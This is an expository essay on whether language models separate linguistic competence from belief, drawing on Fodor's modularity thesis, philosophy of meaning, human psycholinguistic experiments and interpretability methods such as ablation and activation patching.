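# Modularity and the separability of linguistic competence from belief in language models

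## Fodor's nine marks of a module and what each means in a transformer

In cognitive science, a module is a processing system that does one kind of work largely independently of the rest of the mind. The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) gave the idea its best-known form in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He argued that the systems behind perception and language processing are modules. On his view, a hearer's language system analyses an utterance without drawing on what the hearer believes or wants.

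The same question applies to language models. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Successful models write grammatical prose and answer questions about chemistry or tax law. Their designers built in neither a grammar nor a store of facts, so a single network must have learned both in training. The two may still be separate within that network. It may contain a part that computes what a sentence means (a semantic component), and that part may or may not draw on the model's beliefs. A belief here is a stored claim about the world that governs the model's answers across different wordings and is used in its inferences. This definition leaves open whether models really believe anything.

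Whether damage to language can leave belief intact, and vice versa, is a separate question from whether belief flows into language processing while it runs. Suppose a word processor's spelling checker looks up proper names in the user's address book. Outside information then flows into the checker's work all the time, but deleting the checker does nothing to the address book, and deleting the address book leaves the checker working on every ordinary word.

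### Input systems and central systems

Fodor divided the mind into input systems and central systems. The sense organs turn light and sound into signals, and input systems use these signals to compute hypotheses about what is out there, such as a chair, a voice or a sentence of English. Central systems compare these hypotheses with everything else the person knows to determine what the person believes and decides to do. Fodor considered only the input systems modular.

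Fodor's own short argument for this conclusion, in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985), starts from reflexes. If a trusted friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you blink anyway. The reflex involves no inference and takes no account of what you believe or want, whereas choosing a chess move requires inference and depends on your beliefs and goals. Early cognitive psychologists noticed that perception also involves inference, because the signal at the eye or ear never fully settles what caused it. They assumed that perception must therefore draw on a person's knowledge in general. Fodor thought this was a plain mistake. Inference needs premises, but those premises may come from a small store of information reserved for perception. The need for inference shows that perception uses some background information, but gives no reason to think it uses all of it.

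Fodor cited the persistence of illusions as evidence that at least some of what a person knows and wants does not reach the visual system. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length end in arrowheads that point opposite ways, and one line looks longer. It still looks longer to someone who has measured both and knows they are equal, and even a strong wish for the illusion to stop has no effect.

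The matching example for language is a parser, the system that works out the structure of an utterance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) quotes Fodor's 1984 account, in which the parser infers from properties of the sound what kind of linguistic item the speaker intended. Its premises are information from the ear about the sound and information from an internal grammar about the language, "and nothing else". It does not use the hearer's beliefs about the speaker or the topic. In the 1985 paper, Fodor compared a module to a special-purpose computer with its own database. The module can use only that database and the current stimulus, and at least some information available elsewhere in the mind is not available to it. This restriction is called informational encapsulation, and it is the most important property of a module in his theory.

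Fodor argued that central systems could not work in the same way because of how people form beliefs. Any belief may bear on any other, a property he called isotropy. Botany could in principle constrain astronomy, if somebody saw the connection. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) cites the philosophers Currie and Sterelny, who observed that the detective story depends on improbable, faraway facts turning out to bear on whether someone is credible. People also judge a belief by how well it fits with the rest of their beliefs, a property Fodor called "Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* quotes his example of the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow, which complicates matters a good deal for someone who planned to sail to Chicago, and not at all for someone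 who planned to fly. How much a thought complicates matters therefore depends on what else the person believes and plans.

A system that forms conclusions by weighing what a person believes needs wide access to those beliefs. It therefore cannot be encapsulated, because encapsulation is the lack of such access. The argument does not depend on neurons, so it should also hold for a network that forms conclusions by weighing stored claims. The network would need access to a wide range of claims, but it would not have to consult all of them each time.

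### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In OLMo-2 7B, an open model from the institute Allen AI, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers (Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier, 2026, *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*).

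Each layer has two main parts, shown in a diagram in *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025). One is a set of attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. The other is an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a bank of artificial neurons that works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their results to the vector instead of replacing it. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the network's weights, billions of numbers in a large model, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.

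The residual stream complicates the question of modularity because any later layer can read what an earlier layer writes to it, unless something in between has cancelled it. The standard architecture does not isolate any component from this shared information. If a component has no access to the model's beliefs, training must have produced weights that ignore the directions in the residual stream where those beliefs are represented.

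Within a single pass, the transformer's architecture lets information move only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. A fact that first appears in the residual stream at layer 20 can affect what layer 5 computes only through words the model writes, which then return as input. This comes closest to the rigid, architectural restriction that Fodor had in mind. However, it only keeps knowledge retrieved in later layers from affecting early processing, and some stored knowledge may enter early.

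### The nine marks

Fodor listed nine marks of a module. A system counts as modular if it has most of them to an interesting extent, and encapsulation matters most. The comparison below explains what each mark means in a transformer. The human examples come mainly from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

| Mark | In people | In a transformer | Does it separate anything there? |
|---|---|---|---|
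| Domain specificity | A system deals with a narrow subject matter, such as faces or sentences | Certain neurons or directions respond to, or matter for, one kind of material only | Yes, and researchers can test it |
| Mandatory operation | English speakers cannot hear English as mere noise | Every token passes through every layer | Hardly at all |
| Limited central access | People can report what a sentence meant, but not the steps by which they parsed it | Later layers, or the model's own reports, cannot use a component's intermediate results | Yes, and researchers can test it |
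| Fast processing | Half a second or less | One pass through a fixed number of layers per token | Hardly at all |
| Informational encapsulation | The illusion survives knowledge of the true lengths | A component computes the same thing whatever beliefs and goals the rest of the model holds | Yes; this is the main test |
| Shallow outputs | Vision delivers "dog" or "chair", not "proton" | A component's output carries structure or literal meaning, with no verdict on truth | Partly; it depends on where meaning ends |
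| Fixed neural architecture | Circumscribed brain circuitry that serves one system alone | The same small set of units serves language on every input, and serves nothing else | Partly |
| Characteristic breakdowns | Loss of grammar, or of face recognition, with other abilities intact | Disabling some units ruins one ability and spares another | Yes, and researchers can test it |
| Characteristic development | Single words at about 12 months, complex grammar at about 24 | Abilities appear in a regular order during training | Weakly |

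Speed and mandatory operation are important marks of a language module in humans. People can repeat speech as they hear it with a lag of about 250 milliseconds, roughly one syllable. Fodor also pointed out that English speakers know what Swedish and Chinese sound like but struggle to say what English sounds like, because they can't help hearing it as language. These observations have little counterpart in a transformer. A standard dense model uses all its weights to process every token, and recalling the capital of France takes the same number of layers as making a verb agree with its subject. Speed at most separates what a model does in one pass from what it works out over hundreds of written words, and factual recall can happen in one pass. Some models have a router that sends each token through only part of the network, but the routing is also automatic.

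Mandatory operation in people means that their perceptual systems run regardless of what they want, which is one aspect of those systems' encapsulation. A model may have goals in the thin sense of a stable tendency to steer its outputs towards some outcome. All its layers run whatever the goal. The more interesting question, which falls under encapsulation, is whether the goal changes what the language-processing layers compute.

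"Fixed architecture" is ambiguous in a similar way. The weights of a model do not change once training stops, so in one sense every part of the model is fixed, and the mark cannot distinguish modules from the rest. Strong localisation in Fodor's sense also requires circuitry that is limited in extent and serves only one system. Brain circuitry often serves more than one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the fusiform face area, which was once thought to serve only face perception but also responds to cars and birds.

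Limited central access restricts the information that other processes can get from a module, whereas encapsulation restricts the information the module itself can use. In a transformer, this mark can be tested in two ways. The first is to check whether later layers can use a component's intermediate results, which the residual stream makes likely by default. The second is to check whether the model can describe its internal processing, such as how it determined which noun a pronoun refers to. A model might fail the second test even if all its later layers had that information.

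Recording a component's activity and intervening on it can give different answers about domain specificity. A neuron may respond only to sentences yet make no difference to how the model handles them. To find out what a component is needed for, researchers use ablation, which means removing or neutralising it to see what fails. Ablation also tests for characteristic breakdowns, for which the evidence from humans is strong. AlKhamissi and colleagues cite studies in which people with brain damage confined to the language areas lost linguistic abilities but kept arithmetic, general reasoning and the ability to understand other minds. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) likewise describes a dedicated language network in the brain. It adds that language models' internal representations predict this network's activity to a considerable degree, though the correspondence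 is not one-to-one. This is a reason to look for a similar split in models, but it isn't evidence that the split exists, because a model could resemble the language areas and still use the same units for language and reasoning.

### Grammar before knowledge

Only developmental order can already be judged fairly clearly from training records. The relevant contrast is between formal linguistic competence (getting the form of language right) and functional linguistic competence (using language to reason, recall facts and understand situations and people).

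AlKhamissi and colleagues tested eight models of the Pythia family, using 34 published copies of each, saved over about 300 billion tokens of training. They measured formal competence with two collections of grammar tests. One of them, BLiMP, has 67 tasks of 1,000 sentence pairs each. Each pair contains an acceptable sentence and a nearly identical unacceptable one, and the model passes if it gives the acceptable one the higher probability. They measured functional competence with six sets of questions on science, physical and social situations, and common sense, again taking the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer. Formal competence levelled off at about 4 billion tokens, a little over one per cent of the way through training. Functional competence appeared later and was still growing long afterwards. The three smallest models mostly did not rise above chance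 on the functional tests, so the comparison relies on the other five.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier found the same order in OLMo-2 7B, which they tested at ten points in training between 1 billion and about 4 trillion tokens. At around 10 billion tokens, the model began to prefer "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" to "Whose should Tonya wear hat?" and to pass similar tests. It also began to write well-formed prose between 5 and 13 billion tokens. School science, mathematical word problems and everyday inference came later. The two papers used different models and partly different tests, and grammar emerged at somewhat different points in each.

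The learning curves support a module less than their neatness suggests. Fodor meant that a module develops on an innate schedule, triggered by experience and much the same in every child. A transformer starts from random weights and learns everything. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier found that the same model learned French and Chinese grammar later and more slowly than English, as one would expect from its mostly English training text, so exposure set the schedule. The first of the measured abilities to appear was telling correctly nested brackets from incorrectly nested ones, which is not linguistic and may need only simple pattern-matching.

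The tests also have limits. Untrained Pythia models, which have random weights, scored above chance on the formal benchmarks and exactly at chance on the functional ones. So a model can score above chance on a grammar test for reasons other than grammar, and the grammar tests may simply be easier than the functional ones. A single undivided system that learned easy and frequent regularities first would show the same order of development. A part of the network that matured early could also acquire connections later in training that let beliefs influence it. The developmental record is therefore only weak evidence about dissociation and no evidence about encapsulation.

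### What encapsulation is not

Domain specificity is the property that people most often mistake for encapsulation. It concerns what a system is about, whereas encapsulation concerns what information the system can draw on. Chandra and colleagues give the example of SQL, a language used only for querying databases. SQL contains no knowledge of flats or railway stations, but it can find the cheapest two-bedroom flats within a mile of a station because programmers supply the listings and a function for calculating the distance. It is thus highly specialised but constantly uses outside knowledge. A file-compression program, by contrast, accepts any file but uses nothing beyond that file and its own code.

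Chandra and colleagues propose that people's understanding of other minds works rather like SQL, and they call such a system encapsulated. They use the word in a weaker sense than Fodor did, following the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who distinguished narrow-scope from wide-scope encapsulation. A narrow-scope system, which is what Fodor had in mind, cannot draw on information held outside it, while a wide-scope system can draw on some outside information but not all of it at once. Carruthers used the weaker notion to argue that even central systems might be modular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a system encapsulated only in the wide sense counts as unencapsulated in Fodor's. The narrow sense is the better one for asking whether belief influences language, because a semantic component that consulted a few well-chosen beliefs for each sentence would still be encapsulated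 in the wide sense, although Fodor's notion rules out such consultation.

*Moderately Massive Modularity* addresses a second confusion by pointing out that encapsulation concerns the database a module uses to process its input, not limits on the input itself. This distinction matters in a transformer because the input to a layer is the residual stream, which holds the sentence and anything earlier layers have added, including stored facts. If all of that counts as input, every component is encapsulated by definition. Anyone who tests for encapsulation therefore has to define the input in advance, presumably as the words and their arrangement, and count claims retrieved during processing as coming from outside it.

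Cognitive impenetrability, a term from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, is similar to encapsulation. A system is cognitively impenetrable if beliefs and goals do not directly influence how it works. An encapsulated system is closed to all other outside information as well, so on the usual account encapsulation implies impenetrability, but not the reverse. The standard illustration is the McGurk effect, in which people who watch a mouth say "ga" while a loudspeaker plays "ba" tend to hear "da". If hearing speech draws on sight, it is not encapsulated, but it may still be closed to belief. Similarly, a language component in a model could be open to the layout of a document but closed to the model's claims about the world. Evidence that belief penetrates a component would therefore refute encapsulation, but evidence that it does not would establish only impenetrability.

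The remaining mark is dissociation. The spelling checker with the address book was dissociable without being encapsulated. A component can also be encapsulated without being dissociable, and this is hard to avoid in language models. If a component parses every sentence without drawing on the model's beliefs, destroying it will still make the model fail at questions about history, because the model can no longer understand the questions. So when experimenters cannot damage language without also lowering scores on text-based tests of knowledge, that does not show that language and knowledge are one system.

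### Prinz's objection and the replies

Many philosophers and psychologists doubt that even input systems are encapsulated. The philosopher Jesse Prinz made the most wide-ranging criticism in 2006. He argued that perceptual and linguistic systems rarely have the marks on Fodor's list, and that information enters them from other senses and from what people know.

The McGurk effect is the best-known case of one sense affecting another. Defenders of Fodor can answer that speech perception is a single module that takes in both sound and sight. This seems fair for speech but works less well for the double-flash illusion, in which people who see one flash and hear two beeps report two flashes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no plausible single system that processes both the flash and the beeps.

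Downward leaks matter more here because they would let belief affect language processing. Fodor had already set three conditions for an experiment to show one. First, the background information must come from outside the module's own database. Showing that people recognise words better than non-words is not enough, because a language module may well contain a lexicon. Second, the effect must be on perception, not on later judgement. If implausible sentences take longer only because hearers cannot believe that anyone would say them, the delay arises in central systems. Third, the mechanism must be the one used in ordinary conditions, not a backup for very noisy signals. By the second condition, a changed answer from a language model proves little, because layers after those that process the sentence could have changed it.

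Some apparent leaks disappear under this treatment. People who throw a heavy ball at a target judge the target to be farther away than people who throw a light one do. The difference vanished when experimenters told participants to report only how far away the target looked, which suggests that effort had changed their judgement but not their perception.

Another challenge is that susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer illusion varies with culture and age. Some hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari are nearly immune to it. McCauley and Henrich, who raised the point, took it to show that experience can reshape perception over years, but granted that it does not show a belief altering what someone sees at the moment of looking. The same distinction applies to language models. Training on text about the world shapes the whole network, including whatever does the parsing. If that influence counted against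 encapsulation, no learned system could be encapsulated. The test should be whether a stored claim affects how the model processes a sentence during that same forward pass.

David Caplan, a neurologist whose commentary appeared alongside Fodor's 1985 paper, raised a different worry. Most of what a person knows has no bearing on the syntax of a sentence, so a system with access to all of it would still look encapsulated most of the time. A test that finds no effect of belief is therefore evidence of encapsulation only if the belief would have been useful for the task.

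Phoneme restoration is the hardest case for Fodor. When an experimenter replaces the "s" in "legislatures" with a cough, listeners still hear the whole word. Fodor can easily explain this, because only one word in the listener's lexicon fits. But listeners also hear "wheel" in "the *eel is on the axle" and "peel" in "the *eel is on the orange". Both words are in the lexicon, so a plain list of words can't determine which one listeners hear. They must also draw on a connection between wheels and axles. If that connection is part of what the words mean, a language module could store it and stay encapsulated. If it is instead something people know about carts and cars, their beliefs are affecting what they hear.

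## Where knowing the meaning of words ends and believing things begins

"Bachelors are unmarried" and "Dutch trains are yellow" are both true, but people seem to know them in different ways. Anyone who understands the word "bachelor" can tell that the first is true without checking on any bachelors. To know the second, someone who understands the words must also have seen the trains or heard about them from someone who has. The link between wheels and axles, which helps listeners hear "wheel" when its first sound is missing, is harder to classify as knowledge of meaning or belief about the world.

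If a principled line separates knowledge of word meaning from belief, an experimenter can specify that an encapsulated semantic component may use all of the former and none of the latter. Otherwise, someone has to decide what counts as belief before the claim that a component doesn't use any has a definite meaning.

### Quine's circle

Philosophers call sentences of the first kind analytic and sentences of the second kind synthetic. An analytic statement is supposed to be true because of what its words mean, whatever the facts are. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, argued that nobody had managed to explain the difference between the two kinds. He accepted that some statements are true by logic alone. "No unmarried man is married" stays true however one reinterprets "man" and "married", provided that "no" and "un-" keep their sense. But "No bachelor is married" becomes a truth of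 logic only when "unmarried man" replaces "bachelor", and that replacement is legitimate only if the two expressions are synonyms.

Analyticity depends on synonymy, and Quine asked what synonymy is. A dictionary cannot settle this, because the people who write dictionaries report synonyms that already exist in usage. Defining synonyms as expressions that can replace each other in any sentence without making a true sentence false leads back to analyticity. If every creature with a heart also has a kidney, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" can replace each other in many sentences, although they differ in meaning. Sentences containing "necessarily" would distinguish them, since creatures with hearts don't necessarily have kidneys. But "necessarily" in this sense means much the same as "analytically", the notion that needed explaining. MIT's *Quine's Two Dogmas*, a course handout,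 describes the result as a tight circle of terms, each definable only through the others.

Quine thought that a person's beliefs are tested against experience as a group. When an observation conflicts with them, the person can give up any one of them, even one that looks true by definition, if they adjust others.

This argument is less damaging to the idea of a semantic component than it first appears. Encapsulation requires a boundary in the mechanism, but that boundary need not follow any principle. A spelling checker can consult only its word list, even if the list includes "Paris" and leaves out "Utrecht" for no good reason. A network's sentence processing might likewise have access to some of the network's information and not the rest. If Quine is right, there is no reason to expect this division to match the one between definitions and facts.

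### Davidson's package

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave a different argument in the early 1970s. Suppose that a ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls are two-masted boats that differ in where the smaller mast stands. Your companion may have misjudged where the mast is, or she may use "yawl" for the boats that you call ketches. The remark fits both explanations, so you need to know what she believes to find out what she means, and vice versa.

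Davidson's solution was to assume that a speaker is mostly right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, and to work out the meanings of her words from there. He called this the principle of charity. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, note that Davidson also made coherence a precondition of having beliefs, so something unconnected to the rest of a person's thinking would not count as a belief.

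The same difficulty would arise with a language model that has been altered and now writes "Dutch trains are white". It might have a new belief about trains, or it might have started using "white" to mean yellow. If it still describes snow as white and bananas as yellow, the first explanation is much better. But the evidence that its meanings are unchanged then consists largely of unchanged beliefs about other things. Davidson's argument is therefore compatible with changing a few of a system's beliefs and leaving meaning intact, but not with a system that has lost nearly all its beliefs and still means something by its words. The argument also concerns what an interpreter can attribute to a whole speaker, so it does not settle whether some part of that speaker processes sentences without drawing on the rest.

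### Two replies

Some philosophers drew the stronger conclusion that what a word means depends on everything its user believes about the thing it refers to, a view called meaning holism. Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore attacked this view in *Holism* (1992). They reconstructed a common argument for it, which says that some of a word's connections to other words fix its meaning, that Quine showed no principle separates those connections from the rest, and that all of them must therefore fix its meaning. If that were right, two people who disagreed about the colour of Dutch trains would mean different things by "train", and so would not really be disagreeing. Nobody could learn something new about trains without changing the meaning of the word.

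Fodor and Lepore thought the first step was mistaken. Fodor held that the concepts behind single words have no internal structure. In his view, a concept is about trains because of how it is connected to actual trains, whatever else its owner thinks about them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this theory informational atomism. Fodor and Lepore also objected to Davidson that an interpreter's difficulties in finding out what someone means do not show what meaning consists in.

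Atomism makes it possible to separate meaning from belief, but it has a strange consequence for testing that separation. If no connection between words is part of meaning, then "bachelors are unmarried" expresses a belief, just as "Dutch trains are yellow" does. Someone could in principle have the concept of a bachelor without realising that bachelors are unmarried. So a model that lost this inference would have lost a belief, and its semantic component might be undamaged.

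The British philosopher Emma Borg proposed a more specific design in *Minimal Semantics* (2004). On her account, a module of Fodor's kind takes the words of a sentence and their arrangement and produces its literal content, which is what the world would have to be like for the sentence to be true. The module has no access to the speaker's intentions. When a parent tells a child with a cut finger "You're not going to die", the literal content is that the child will live for ever. The child works out that the parent means "not from this cut" by a separate process. Borg leaves that process outside the module because it may draw on anything the child believes, which is also why Fodor left belief formation out.

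Borg's critics reply that many words have no usable literal content until knowledge of the world supplies it. If Bill finished the book, he presumably read it, whereas a goat that finished the book ate it. Borg's defenders can answer that the literal content in both cases is only that someone finished doing something with a book, and that world knowledge adds the reading or eating later. This keeps the module separate from world knowledge, but it leaves the module's output with rather little content.

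These positions were developed for human speakers. Extended to a language model, they lead to different expectations about dissociation and encapsulation.

| View | Can meaning survive the loss of beliefs? | Does belief influence the component while it processes a sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| Quine | Partly, but no principle says which losses are losses of meaning | Open; any boundary in the network may fall in an arbitrary place |
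| Davidson | Yes if the model loses a few beliefs, no if it loses most of them | Open |
| Fodor and Lepore | Yes, and even "bachelors are unmarried" may go | Open; Fodor's separate theory of modules predicts no influence |
| Borg | Yes, as far as literal content is concerned | No |

### Yellow trains and amorous peanuts

Borg's prediction is the easiest to refute, and experiments on people have tested something close to it. In 2004 the Dutch neuroscientist Peter Hagoort and three colleagues recorded the brain activity of 30 people as they read sentences one word at a time. Each sentence had three versions, such as "The Dutch trains are yellow/white/sour and very crowded". Dutch trains are yellow, as Dutch people know, so the "white" version is false. The "sour" version hardly makes sense, because sourness has to do with taste and food.

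The team measured the N400, a negative wave in the brain's electrical activity that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is larger when the word is harder to fit with what came before. Both "white" and "sour" produced a larger N400 than "yellow", and both effects began at about 300 milliseconds. If people first worked out what a sentence means and only then compared it with what they know, the effect of "sour" should have begun earlier. The two effects were statistically indistinguishable in their distribution over the scalp, though the effect of "sour" was slightly larger. In brain scans with the same sentences, both kinds of error increased activity in the left inferior prefrontal cortex. The team concluded that the brain uses word meaning and world knowledge at the same time.

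"White" and "sour" are different words, which might have affected the comparison. Dudschig, Maienborn and Kaup (2016) therefore kept the critical word the same across conditions, and their results were consistent with the original ones.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that readers work out a sentence's full meaning before using any world knowledge. They are weaker evidence against encapsulation. A voltage at the scalp sums the activity of very many neurons, so an encapsulated system that delivers its results word by word and a second system that immediately checks them against memory could both contribute to the same wave. Dutch readers have presumably also met "yellow" near "trains" many times, and a language module could store that association as a fact about words. False words did lead to a burst of fast oscillations, though, whereas senseless ones led to stronger slow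 oscillations. The brain evidently registers which kind of problem it has met, but perhaps only after combining word meaning with world knowledge.

Two years later, Nieuwland and Van Berkum, in *When Peanuts Fall in Love*, asked whether a story could cancel one of the most basic features of a word's meaning, whether it refers to a living thing. They played 60 short Dutch stories to students. In one, a patient with emotional problems consults a psychotherapist. The patient is a sailor in one version and a yacht in the other. Among the 24 students whose recordings were usable, "yacht" produced a larger N400 than "sailor" in the first sentence. By the third sentence the nouns no longer differed, though the verb "consoled" still caused slightly more difficulty in the yacht version, as if listeners could see the oddity coming. By the fifth sentence the verbs didn't differ either.

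The second experiment, with 42 other students, makes it unlikely that the first group had simply stopped paying attention to such silly stories. The students heard about a woman watching a peanut dance and sing about a girl he had just met. They then heard either that the peanut was salted or that he was in love. "Salted" suits peanuts in general, while "in love" suits only this one. "Salted" produced the larger N400, although "in love" should have been harder to process if the ordinary features of words took priority.

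A semantic component that rejected "the peanut was in love" because of the dictionary meanings of its words could not easily explain this result. Borg's theory can accommodate it more easily. The sentence has a clear literal content, even though it is false of real peanuts, and the N400 may reflect how well that content fits the story after the module has produced it. The students were also responding to text they had just heard, without coming to believe that peanuts fall in love. In a language model, the earlier part of a story belongs to the input, so the same result would be compatible with a component that has access to the whole text but to none of the model's stored claims.

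### Two senses of "bug"

Defenders of encapsulation most often cited an experiment on single words. David Swinney carried it out in 1979, and Onifer and Swinney (1981) describe it in *Accessing lexical ambiguities during sentence comprehension*. People listened to sentences containing an ambiguous word while strings of letters appeared on a screen, and they had to decide as quickly as possible whether each string was a word. People decide faster when the word is related to something that has just become active in their minds.

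In one experiment, people listened to a sentence about a janitor who finds roaches, insects and other bugs, in which the earlier words rule out hidden microphones. When a word appeared on a screen just as "bugs" ended, they still recognized it faster if it was related to either sense, such as "ant" or "spy", than if it was unrelated. Four syllables later, only words like "ant" had an advantage. This suggests that an encapsulated system retrieves every sense of a word regardless of context, and a later process discards the wrong ones.

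A rival explanation is that people may try a word's most common sense first and look for another only if it doesn't fit. Because different people favour different senses, the averages would make it look as though everyone had retrieved both. Onifer and Swinney tested this with 16 words that had one dominant sense, which on average 89 per cent of people thought of first. Even when the sentence called for the dominant sense, people responded faster to words related to the rare one immediately after hearing the ambiguous word. This effect was gone a second and a half later. The encapsulated account predicts this result, which counts against a search that stops at the first sense that fits.

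St. John's *Hitting the Right Pitch*, however, pointed out a statistical weakness in this evidence. Encapsulation predicts that context makes no difference at first, so researchers counted every failure to find a significant difference as support for encapsulation. But a small experiment can easily miss a small difference. St. John pooled 18 tests from seven studies, including Swinney's. In nearly all of them, the sense that fitted the sentence had a slight advantage from the start, and the combined difference was significant (p = .01), with an average size of half a standard deviation. Swinney's two tests had shown a difference in the same direction, but it was not significant. Four of the 18 tests lacked exact figures, so St. John gave them deliberately cautious values.

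The pooled result suggests that context gives the fitting sense of a word an early advantage but doesn't prevent the other sense from becoming active. Defenders of encapsulation can still argue that "roaches" and "insects" help "ant" because all three are linked inside the lexicon. One of the pooled studies tried to remove such links by using phrases like "played a spade". The advantage was then 18 milliseconds for words related to the fitting sense and 15 for words related to the other, which is no real difference. St. John objected that phrases this short provide hardly any context. This is the same disagreement as the one over wheels and axles, and reaction times alone are unlikely to resolve it.

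None of these experimenters varied what people believed. Hagoort's team relied on a belief that its Dutch readers already shared, since researchers cannot temporarily make 30 people believe that Dutch trains are white. Researchers can try to change a language model's beliefs in this way, provided they can tell what the model believes.

### What a model's beliefs could be

Offering people bets is one way to find out how strongly they believe something. A language model has no use for the winnings, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking inside it for a representation of truth. They mean some way in which the model marks a sentence as true or false, then uses the mark in choosing what to write. Researchers often look for such marks with a probe, a small separate program that reads the model's internal activity and classifies sentences as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards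 for deciding whether a probe has found anything like a belief, and a representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

The first requirement is accuracy, meaning that most of the beliefs the probe reports should be true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. This requirement descends from Davidson's principle of charity. Accuracy alone is not enough. Early probes built by the computer scientists Azaria and Mitchell did well on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France", but when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences with "not" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60. The probes had picked up something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences.

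Coherence requires the reported beliefs to be roughly consistent with each other and to stay the same when the wording changes. Researchers can check this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent model should not be confident in both answers. Coherence is too weak by itself, because a probe that tracked what most Westerners believe might also meet this requirement.

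Uniformity means that the same representation works for different subjects, so that a probe trained on cities can also read beliefs about numbers. The evidence is mildly discouraging. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Marks and Tegmark in which the direction that separated true from false differed even between plain and negated statements about cities. They regard uniformity as partly a convenience, because a model that tracked truth piecemeal would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would struggle to read them.

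The last standard, use, is whether the representation affects what the model does. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. A researcher then shifts the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true towards false. If the model recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation as a belief.

Coherence and use matter most for separating belief from meaning. They correspond to the two parts of the working definition, which says that a belief governs answers across wordings and takes part in inference. Uniformity is helpful but not required. Accuracy is best treated as a check on the probe, because an experimenter who plants the false claim that Dutch trains are white wants the model to believe it.

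The coherence standard brings Quine's problem back. Herrmann and Levinstein expect a model to have the same belief about "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". These sentences are equivalent because of what "left" and "right" mean, not because of any rule of logic, and somebody has to decide this before the test begins. If a model starts to treat them differently after an intervention, the coherence test by itself cannot show whether it has become incoherent about cups and dogs or no longer understands "left".

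### Drawing the line by decision

An experimenter who cannot find a principled boundary has to stipulate one. One workable rule counts a claim as a belief if someone could come to reject it and still use all its words as before. "Dutch trains are yellow" counts as a belief, since the railway could repaint its trains tomorrow. "Bachelors are unmarried" does not, because a person who rejected it would be using "bachelor" in a new way. Knowledge of meaning then includes grammar, the meanings of words, and whatever else is needed to determine what would make a sentence true. Quine would rightly object that "using words as before" still relies on synonymy. The rule is a convention, but researchers can apply it in much the same way and publish their lists of beliefs in advance.

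The safest material for experiments is particular facts that could easily have been otherwise, such as colours, capitals and dates. Disputed claims, such as those about wheels and axles or that peanuts cannot fall in love, are better left out. An experimenter who needs them can run the analysis twice, counting them first as knowledge of meaning and then as belief. If the result changes, it depends on how those claims were classified.

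Quine allowed one clear case of synonymy, in which someone introduces a new expression purely as an abbreviation. Experimenters can use this exception by teaching a model that a "dax" is an unmarried plumber and, separately, that most daxes live in Leeds. The first statement is true because the experimenters defined the word that way, while the second is an ordinary claim about the world. The network doesn't have to treat the two differently. If it did, and the difference also appeared for other invented words, that would be some evidence that the model itself separates meaning from belief.

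## How an intervention could test whether a semantic component is encapsulated

Researchers can test whether a semantic component is encapsulated by changing one of the model's beliefs and comparing the component's output for the same sentence before and after the change. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, imagine a scientist who can record and change any part of a brain during a task. They note that researchers often have this kind of access to artificial networks, limited only by computing resources. But changing a network can have effects that its normal operation would never produce, so the test's result depends heavily on how researchers intervene.

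### Five kinds of intervention

The simplest method is ablation. If a model can't name a country's capital after a researcher sets one neuron's activity to zero, that neuron presumably helped recall capitals. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) give this example in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* but warn against relying on this method. Neurons' activity is seldom exactly zero, so later layers receive input unlike any from training and may fail for that reason alone. Mean ablation, which replaces the neuron's activity with its average over many inputs, is less disruptive but can still create unnatural combinations of activity.

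Activation patching replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researcher saves one component's activity on that prompt, then inserts it while the model runs on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now writes "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are. This change of answer is more informative than a failure after ablation, because almost any damage can make a model fail, but few changes will make it give one particular wrong answer.

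Patching every neuron in turn is slow, because each one needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used it on pairs of problems such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron they multiplied two numbers:

estimated effect = (activity on the altered problem − activity on the original) × gradient

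The gradient measures how much the model's preference between the two answers changes per unit of the neuron's activity. If each unit lowers the preference for the original answer by 2 and the neuron's activity rises by 0.5, the estimated effect is −1. The method assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in activity, which is only roughly true, so researchers still need to check the most important neurons with a real intervention.

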